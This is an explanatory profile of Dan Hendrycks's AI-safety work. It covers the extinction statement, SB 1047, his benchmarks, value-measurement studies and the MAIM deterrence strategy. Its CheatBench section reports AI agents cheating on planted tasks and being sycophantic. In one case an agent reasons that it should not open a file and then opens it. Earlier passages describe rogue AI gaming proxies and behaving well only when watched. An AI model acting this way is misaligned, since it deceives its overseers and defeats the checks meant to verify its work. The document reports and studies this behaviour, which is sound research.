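# Dan Hendrycks on X: his posts on AI risk and strategy

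## The extinction statement and the campaign for SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

Dan Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who founded and directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and organises public statements on the risks of artificial intelligence. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. His early technical work includes GELU, a mathematical function used inside neural networks. According to the biography copied in Longterm Wiki's *Dan Hendrycks, Author at TechPolicy.Press*, the most advanced models use it more than any other function of its kind. CAIS had more than a dozen employees when Time magazine profiled him in 2023. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

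Hendrycks uses his account on X, formerly Twitter, to publicise the centre's statements, papers and tests of AI systems, as well as his own political positions. He posted as @DanHendrycks, but by July 2026 the account's handle was @hendrycks. He has advised xAI, Scale AI and Meta, but said in November 2026 that he no longer advises AI companies.

In 2023 and 2024, Hendrycks put most of his public effort into a one-sentence warning about human extinction, which hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed, and a California bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. The warning succeeded almost immediately. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

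### The case for catastrophic risk

Hendrycks explained the reasoning behind both campaigns in two long papers for a general audience, which he posted in 2023. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by their cause.

Malicious use covers people who do harm on purpose. The paper's example is a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system that designed non-toxic drug molecules and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. In an AI race, companies and armies deploy systems they know to be unsafe because their rivals will. Militaries might, for instance, automate cyberwarfare to the point where an accident escalates before any human can step in. Organizational risks are accidents like the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, such as a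 laboratory leaking a dangerous model or having it stolen. The last category, rogue AIs, concerns the systems themselves. An AI might pursue a flawed measure of success to an extreme, which the paper calls proxy gaming, or behave well only while people are watching.

The paper describes its method as asking what could go wrong, and it acknowledges that some of its scenarios rule each other out. It therefore argues that several routes to disaster are possible, without showing how likely any of them is. Hendrycks was more willing to give odds in interviews. He told Time that an international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that kills all or most of humanity. That is his personal estimate, and it assumes that the arms race happens.

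Hendrycks stressed competition more than any other danger, and he had already set out a theory of it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues there that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He uses the word in the biological sense, in which an agent is selfish if it acts in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions.

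He bases the first premise on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI seems to meet all three. Firms and armies will run many different agents, developers build new systems from the code and data of old ones, and customers and competitors copy some designs more than others. Neither these conditions nor the Price equation, the general formula for how a trait changes in a population, involves genes. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals the covariance of that trait with fitness, divided by average fitness. If agents that bend rules get copied more often than agents that don't, rule-bending becomes more common, regardless of who does the copying.

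To explain why rule-bending agents should get copied more, Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it should tend to do better over many decisions.

Hendrycks argues that competition keeps any one developer from controlling which AI systems survive. He is answering the objection that people build these systems and decide which to keep, so the process is closer to dog breeding, which has produced obliging dogs, than to natural selection. In his view, a careful developer can build an altruistic agent and still lose to a careless one. He also expects companies to drop human checks as months pass without a mistake, and AI systems to eventually design their own successors.

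This answer depends on unsafe traits being good for business, which is not always true. Customers dislike being cheated, and the first trait on Hendrycks's own list of those likely to spread is being useful to the user. His argument is stronger for the second trait, merely appearing useful, because buyers can reward honesty only as far as they can check it. He also concedes that unprecedented coordination could stop the competition, and therefore the selection. Given that concession, the paper can be read more as an argument for regulation than as a prediction.

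### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 Hendrycks announced the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, in a thread on X. Its signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger contributed to the idea for the statement.

The statement was kept short for a practical reason. CAIS said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that each worried expert would know how many others were worried too. A single sentence with no mechanism, date or policy gave them little to disagree about. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the first signatories numbered more than 350 executives, researchers and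 engineers. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and two of the field's most celebrated scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no Meta executives.

The list of signatories made it hard to argue that only outsiders worried about extinction, but it did not prove that the signatories were right or that they agreed on what to do. A year later, Hinton and Bengio backed SB 1047, Amodei gave it lukewarm approval and Altman's company opposed it.

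Critics objected that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology's social effects, saw the existential-risk narrative as a tactic to take up attention that present problems need. Some critics also suspected the industry of promoting the fear to delay regulation, since companies could warn about a hypothetical superintelligence instead of discussing bias or surveillance.

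Hendrycks replied in the same thread that AI poses many other urgent risks besides extinction. The statement's preamble makes the same point, and in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* he named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate problems to address at the same time. This answers the charge that CAIS dismissed present harms. It does not fully answer West, whose point was about attention, because someone who sincerely cares about ten risks can still draw press coverage to only one. The suspicion that the statement was an industry ploy is easier to test, because CAIS soon took a proposal to Sacramento that much of the industry strongly opposed.

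### What SB 1047 would have done

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. CAIS's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored it with the youth group Encode Justice and a progressive nonprofit, Economic Security California Action. Accounts differ on how much of the text came from CAIS. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said that the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Brandon Gorrell (2024), in the online publication Pirate Wires, concluded that the fund had effectively written the bill.

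Hendrycks campaigned for SB 1047 in his own name. Shortly after the bill was introduced, he posted a detailed thread that defended its provisions and linked to a page urging Californians to contact their legislators. He testified for it before a judiciary committee on 2 July 2024. He also posted about it on 3 May, 10 August, 29 August (the day of its final passage) and 30 September (the day after the veto).

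As the California Legislature passed it, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models." Until 2027, that meant models whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in rented computing. The bill also covered a firm that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, if the firm used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

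Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangerous capabilities. The developer then had to follow that protocol and publish a redacted version. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and could not punish employees who reported dangers.

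"Critical harm" had a narrow meaning:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

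Information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

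SB 1047 looks like a selection of the remedies in the *Overview*, which had called for legal liability, external audits and strong information security. The bill included some form of all three. Its third kind of critical harm puts the rogue-AI scenario into statutory language.

### The arguments against it

Developers of open models had the most specific complaint. Anyone can download and alter an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and its maker cannot take it back. Andrew Ng of Stanford called the bill "an assault on open source", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that it rested on an "illusion" of existential risk, according to Zeff (2024), in *California’s legislature just passed AI bill SB 1047*. Fei-Fei Li, also of Stanford, warned that the bill would harm the AI ecosystem, and her criticism of its shutdown requirement circulated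 widely.

Supporters had the better argument on the shutdown requirement. The final text limited a full shutdown to models and copies "controlled by a developer", so nobody would have had to switch off a copy running on a stranger's computer. But the rest of the complaint stands. A developer would still have had to test whether altered copies would pose an unreasonable risk, and take reasonable care that they did not cause critical harm. That would have been manageable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but a company that gives the weights away would have had to predict what strangers would do with them, and withhold them if the risk was too high. Supporters thought that was the correct result for a model that could help make a bioweapon, but it would still have been a real burden on open release.

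More than 130 startup founders objected to SB 1047, as did Google and Meta, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener that his bill would hinder innovation and investment and create arbitrary obstacles. It complained in particular of "shifting thresholds," arguing that training costs were rising, so companies that were small by Silicon Valley standards would soon spend $100 million on a model.

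A Brookings article published while the governor was considering the bill responded that people were arguing about a bill that did not exist, and cited the cost thresholds in the text. These thresholds do weaken the startups' case considerably. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations, but the $100 million floor was set in the statute and adjusted only for inflation. The startups most likely to be covered were those that spent over $10 million adapting someone else's giant model. Such startups are well funded, but they do exist.

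Opponents' third argument was that a model is a general tool, so the state should punish harmful uses and leave the toolmakers alone. Jeremy Nixon, who runs an AI startup, told Zeff that the penalties should fall on the bad actors who cause critical harms, and that probably every model has hazardous capabilities as the bill defined them. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, replied that if Meta releases a model and al-Qaeda fine-tunes it for terrorism, a law on uses has to rely on al-Qaeda to obey California regulations. The reply seems right for harms of that kind, since the threat of punishment won't deter anyone who wants mass casualties. It is much weaker for ordinary commercial uses, where the user is a company the state can find and penalize, but the bill largely didn't cover those uses.

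AI companies split unexpectedly over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that national security questions belong to the federal government. After legislators adopted several of Anthropic's amendments, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the bill on 26 August, calling it "a tough call", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). At a media briefing the same week, Bengio said that companies competing for market share could not be left to "grade their own homework".

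### The Gray Swan dispute

Hendrycks's finances became an issue during the campaign. Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, launched publicly on 16 July 2024 with products for testing and securing AI models. Three days later Gorrell pointed out that SB 1047 would make large developers test their models and hire auditors, that CAIS's lobbying arm had helped to write the bill, and that Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, held shares in a company that might sell to the market the bill would create.

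Hendrycks had already answered the charge on X on 17 July. He wrote that the audits in the bill resembled those of an accounting firm ("did you actually do the stuff you said you did") and did not cover whether the testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them and that he was not involved in any such effort. Gorrell found this unclear at best, arguing that an accountant-style auditor needs test results to examine and that one of Gray Swan's products, Shade, could supply them. He also noted that Hendrycks called himself an adviser on X, while the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

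The final text mostly supports Hendrycks on the audits, since the auditor's job under it is to assess whether the developer complied with its legal duties. But one of those duties was to test models with reasonable care, and a firm that sells testing tools gains when testing is compulsory, so the conflict of interest was real, if indirect. Nothing in Gorrell's account shows that the stake influenced any part of the bill.

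On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. It also said that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Hendrycks posted the decision on X as well (Goldman, 2024). "I divested in order to send a clear signal," he told Zeff, and he invited the billionaire investors on the other side to do the same. The other side did have financial interests. Li had recently founded a startup, reportedly worth a billion dollars, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz.

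Hendrycks's Gray Swan stake was worth far less than the roughly $20 million in AI company equity that Astral Codex Ten reported he gave away under pressure from critics. The $20 million refers to xAI shares that Hendrycks says he turned down.

### The veto and the law that followed

The California Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). After a summer of lobbying and several amendments meant to win over its critics, the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate passed it on 29 August by 29 votes to 9. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

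Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe and that California had a role in regulating such risks, but he objected to the bill's use of model size as a proxy for danger. He argued that covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them, whether or not the setting was high-risk. The co-sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development.

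Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held the view about small models, since opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave small developers alone. The governor's point is reasonable in itself, because training cost is a crude measure of what a model can do, but it explains the veto less well given what he signed a year later. His message also provides some evidence, at least for California, against the old complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. In the 30 days before he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks, Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI.

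Wiener later introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Like SB 1047, it targets frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability, and the large companies that develop them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents. It also extends whistleblower protections and calls for a public computing cluster, an idea that Economic Security California Action had brought to SB 1047. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

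The law firm Steptoe points out that SB 53 omits the shutdown capability and the third-party audits. The law requires the largest developers to tell the public how they manage catastrophic risk, but does not make them hire an outsider to check. It took effect on 1 January 2026. When Newsom signed it, Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that Congress might still override such state rules.

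## Humanity's Last Exam and other tests of AI, 2024 to 2026

SB 1047 and the weaker law that followed it both rely on the ability to measure what an AI model can do. Hendrycks had worked on that problem since his doctorate, and much of his X account consists of results from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. He said in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that the abilities and risks of AI systems can change very quickly, so people need tests that show when a system has become capable of something dangerous.

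Hendrycks's example was a bioweapons project in which doctoral students in virology at Harvard and MIT photographed their benches and petri dishes, told an AI system what they were trying to do, and asked it for the next step. He argued that if AI can pass on such laboratory skills, the ability to create or manipulate a virus would spread from a few hundred specialists to anyone who can get past a model's safeguards. However, the test measures only the quality of the advice, and a novice might still fail to carry it out.

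Most of his benchmarks measure more ordinary abilities. MMLU, from 2020, asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and elementary mathematics. MATH, from 2021, contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. Models at the time solved fewer than 10% of the problems, while a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics solved about 40%. By April 2024 models had improved so much that Hendrycks compared one model's MATH score with his own ability in a post.

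A test can no longer rank the leading models once they all get nearly perfect scores. Models had passed 90% on MMLU by the time Hendrycks started on a replacement. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists later versions of MMLU and MATH among its "legacy" evaluations.

### How Humanity's Last Exam works

The replacement was Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the idea came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought the existing tests were too easy. CAIS built the exam with Scale AI, a data company that Hendrycks advised. They began collecting questions in September 2024, while the governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047.

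*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) drew its questions from nearly 1,000 people, most of them academics or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made successful contributors co-authors of the paper. Every question needed a single answer that a grader could check and that a quick web search would not turn up.

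The organisers then screened the questions by testing them on a panel of existing AI models. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Experts reviewed those in two rounds, and the organisers published 2,500, keeping others private to detect models that had memorised the public set.

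The organisers ask each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, and a second AI model checks the answer against the reference. At launch in early 2025, scores ranged from 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13.4% for its o3-mini. Most of the models were also very overconfident, often reporting near certainty in wrong answers.

Those first scores partly reflect how the organisers chose the questions. They had removed questions that models could answer, and GPT-4o was one of the models they used for this, so it was bound to score close to zero. The later gains are more informative because the questions stayed the same while the models changed.

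Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly. On 2 February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, which scored 26.6%. Hendrycks posted that it was doing well across many topics, and guessed that it helped most in subjects such as medicine, classics and law. Its score was not fully comparable with the launch scores, because the earlier models had answered without looking anything up. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* later reported 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3.

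By October 2026 the organisers had a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on it with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Opus 5.5 and Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. These are different questions from the original 2,500, so the 68% score can't be compared directly with the earlier 13.4%.

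### Errors in the answer key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published literature. It found evidence directly contradicting the reference answers to about 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Its reference answer was "oganesson", a synthetic element of which only a handful of atoms have ever existed, and which chemists expect to be a solid. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* noted that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

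The filter makes this problem worse, because every model fails a question whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and the models can solve 80% of the other 95. The filter then keeps all 5 bad questions and 19 good ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. These figures are only an illustration, but any test that keeps the questions on which models are marked wrong will collect mistakes this way.

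The organisers ran their own check, which Phan and colleagues reported in a later version of the paper. They put expert disagreement with the answers at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They argued that questions in these fields need several reviewers, because one expert may know of an old paper that another has missed. When they rejected a question if even one expert disagreed with its answer, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They also planned ongoing revisions.

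That explains much of the gap between the two estimates, but even the lower one is high for an exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a similar problem in physics, where 16 of 99 questions had wrong or unphysical reference answers. If 15% of the answers are wrong, a flawless solver would score around 85%. Such errors hardly mattered when the best model scored 13%, but they matter a good deal once models pass 50%, because a gap of a few points between the top two models may come from errors in the answer key.

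### A score for general intelligence

Even a clean exam of this kind covers only closed questions with known answers. Phan and colleagues warned that a high score would not by itself show artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. In October 2025 Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed a way to measure that breadth. The co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of language models.

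*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. It bases its scoring on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists have developed from a century of intelligence testing. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each a weight of 10%. A system that scores 100% would count as AGI.

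| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

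GPT-5 scores 57 points. Twenty of these come from full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and another 16 come from knowledge and reasoning. It scores zero for long-term storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

Adding these scores up lets a high score in one ability make up for a total lack of another. The paper acknowledges that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. To address this problem, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a family of averages that penalize low scores more and more severely. One of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the whole result to zero. Averaged over the family, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to about 24%.

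The second number is as arbitrary as the first, since someone has to choose how heavily to penalize a gap. The ten separate scores are more useful than either total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, praises this approach for using established tests and specifying which humans it compares machines with. But it notes that the definition leaves open whether a system must be able to act on its own or only perform well when prompted.

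Hendrycks's other test from that month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), measures whether AI agents can do freelance work that a client would pay for. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. A professional had already completed each one, in about 29 hours on average. AI agents got the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

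The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5, which was rated 57% of the way to AGI, succeeded on 1.7%. These two GPT-5 figures are compatible because a freelance project has many steps, and one corrupted file or missing scene can make an otherwise competent delivery fail. The index also leaves out work that needs a team or a conversation with the client, so 2.5% is not an estimate of the share of all jobs that AI could do. The results date from October 2025 and are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

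### Measuring what models value

A capable system could be harmless or dangerous depending on how it tends to behave, and two of the studies Hendrycks promoted try to measure such tendencies directly. The first, *Utility Engineering* (2025), examines whether language models have coherent values or merely repeat opinions from their training data.

The researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, switching the order in which the outcomes appeared. They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices by assigning each outcome a number. They treated each outcome's utility as having an average and some random spread, so the chance of preferring A to B depended on the gap between the averages relative to the combined spread. If a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers would fit well. They found that the fit improved as models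 became more capable.

The most widely shared finding was about how models value human lives. The researchers varied how many people from each country an outcome would save to estimate how a model's utility grew with that number. They could then estimate how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one in another. In February 2025, Hendrycks said that models valued lives in Pakistan above those in India, then China, then the United States, and called these values internally consistent rather than random biases.

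Critics doubt that such preferences are stable enough to count as preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT found in 2025 that trivial changes in how a survey question is presented can shift a language model's answers more than one would expect from a real opinion. Forced choices are a particular concern because a model that must pick one of two groups to save cannot answer that their lives are worth the same. A slight preference, repeated across thousands of questions, can then look like a precise exchange rate between lives.

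The researchers had anticipated part of this and reported similar utilities when they changed the language and wording of their questions, so the results are unlikely to be pure noise. But this doesn't show that a model would act on the ranking when, for example, allocating medical aid. Hendrycks's post went further than the evidence when it said that these values shape behaviour.

### Agents that cheat

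*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), released in September, avoids this gap by testing what agents do. It gives an agent a hard assignment, makes clear that honest work is expected, and leaves a way to cheat. In one task, the agent plays in a tournament and must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata names a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the metadata doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does.

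The benchmark has ten categories, including mathematical research, protein design, board games and software repair. In nine of them, the score is the share of attempts (for software, the share of tasks) in which the agent tries to cheat. The tenth, sycophancy, measures how far a model's probability estimates move towards what the user wants to hear, as a fraction of the largest possible move. A shift from 60% to 70% is 10 of a possible 40 points, so it scores 25%. The overall rate is the unweighted average of the ten scores.

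Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of the nine agents, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, at 77.9%. GPT-6 Astra came in at 47%. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories, but it cheated 62% of the time in mathematical research, where a background page links to a planted proof. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably stop it, and agents that said they suspected a test cheated no less.

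In the protein task, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had seven designs rejected and then searched for a colleague's files. In its recorded reasoning, it concluded that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but its next command opened the file. For anyone hoping to supervise agents by reading their reasoning, this is more troubling than the average scores.

It is less certain how well these results reflect ordinary use. Cheating rates depend heavily on the software wrapped around a model. Muse Spark 1.3's rate was 41.6% in its maker's own software and 96.6% in a general-purpose alternative. In a chess task, rewording one sentence of the prompt cut cheating sharply. Phan and colleagues also caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

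They report that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, partly because those models found fewer of the planted clues. In creative writing the pattern reversed, with GPT-5 cheating on 95% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 35%. In protein design, GPT-5 cheated on 5% and GPT-6 Astra on 70%.

### What the scores measure

Two years earlier, Hendrycks had co-written *Safetywashing* (2024), which warned about tests of this sort. It examined dozens of models and found that many "safety" benchmarks closely track general capability and the amount of computing used in training. A company can therefore raise its safety score by making its model bigger, then present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The paper proposes reserving the word "safety" for research goals that can be separated empirically from capability.

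CheatBench does fairly well by that standard. The three models that led HLE-Diamond in October 2026 scored within eight points of each other on that test, but their cheating rates were 11%, 47% and 46%. Capability alone cannot explain a difference that large. It still affects the cheating rate, though, because a weak agent that never finds the hidden file looks honest. Humanity's Last Exam and the AGI score are not presented as measures of safety, and a higher score on either is, if anything, a reason to worry sooner.

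Google researchers raised a different doubt in November 2026. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, whose title plays on Hendrycks's, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model does on hard tasks and hide its failures on easy ones. Their 544 questions are easy for people. One example is counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model has to answer consistently correctly over repeated tries and across the family.

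A model that is right 97% of the time on each independent try gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Hendrycks's definition of AGI had already identified this weakness, giving GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10 for visual processing. But Humanity's Last Exam, which made his benchmarks famous, reports the share of hard questions a model gets right, and a laboratory deciding whether to trust an agent with its equipment also needs to know how often the agent fails at easy ones. The Google test can't be used to estimate that rate either, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one leading model had already failed, and preferred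 failures that would look absurd. Their exam, like Hendrycks's, therefore overstates how often models get its kind of question wrong.

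## Superintelligence Strategy and deterrence by sabotage, 2025

In 2025 Hendrycks turned to the rivalry between states. In March he introduced the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* on X and on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated AI risk. He had written it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could upset the balance of power between nuclear states. They expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival that tries to build it first, and they want to turn those threats into a stable form of deterrence.

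The strategy has two other parts, both more conventional. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and developers would guard their models' weights. Competitiveness is about keeping a country strong as AI spreads, through steps such as making more chips at home and admitting more foreign AI scientists.

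Hendrycks and his co-authors reject three other strategies. One is to leave AI developers unrestricted, which they don't consider a credible national security policy. Another is a national monopoly, in which one government races to superintelligence through something like the Manhattan Project. They argue that the government could not hide such a project, and that rivals would treat it as a threat and respond.

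*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a moratorium. It argues that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that states without a reliable way to check on their rivals would suspect them of cheating. This argument is much weaker against a halt that states can verify. That distinction matters because Hendrycks called for a pause in 2026.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

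*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The argument starts with a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the rival will either keep control of the system or lose it.

If the rival keeps control of the system, it may be able to develop new weapons faster than anyone else can respond. Hendrycks gave missile defence as an example in a March 2025 interview with Lawfare. A state that could shoot down every incoming warhead would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation. If the rival loses control, every country is in danger, including the rival itself. The threatened state therefore has a reason to step in before the project finishes. Promises of peaceful intent would not reassure it much, because no one could hold the rival to them afterwards.

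"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, as the most likely route to such a lead. If a recursion fitted a decade of research into one year, a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The recursion would also make a loss of control more likely, since people would supervise very little of the work.

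The threatened state can intervene because large AI projects are hard to protect. They need billions of dollars of hardware in datacenters that are too big and hot to bury easily. Their chips come through fragile supply chains, and most laboratories have weak security. The threatened state could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacenters or power supplies, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

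Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make deterrence by sabotage less dangerous by agreeing on rules in advance. An escalation ladder, from mild interventions to severe ones, would give a government several chances to back down. Building datacenters far from cities would limit deaths if someone attacked one. States would also tell each other which projects they find intolerable, so that nobody sabotages a datacenter that only runs chatbots. Over time, inspections and chips that report their location could replace much of the spying.

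States would also have to leave their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, which is hard to reconcile with nonproliferation. A laboratory would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not enough to keep out a superpower's intelligence service.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at CAIS, replied to the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They stressed that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the threat is to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. They compare MAIM most closely to the American effort to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

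### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research institute, raised a basic objection to MAIM. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it. If the two losses are about equal, the state might as well pursue the project.

An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. State A must decide whether to race for superintelligence while state B threatens to stop the project. A values success at 100 and restraint, in which both states keep the AI they already have, at 40. If p is the chance that B stops the project and S is the value of that outcome to A, racing is worth (1 − p) × 100 + p × S on average. Restraint is better only if p is greater than (100 − 40) / (100 − S).

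On RAND's assumption, S is also 40. Even if B has a 90% chance of stopping the project, racing is worth 46, more than the 40 from not racing. But a state that races and fails has also spent heavily on the project and made an enemy. If that lowers S to 20, racing at the same odds is worth 28, less than not racing.

| Invented case | Success | If B stops the project | Restraint | Chance of being stopped at which A is indifferent |
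|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the project costs no more than giving it up | 100 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| A also loses its investment | 100 | 20 | 40 | 75% |
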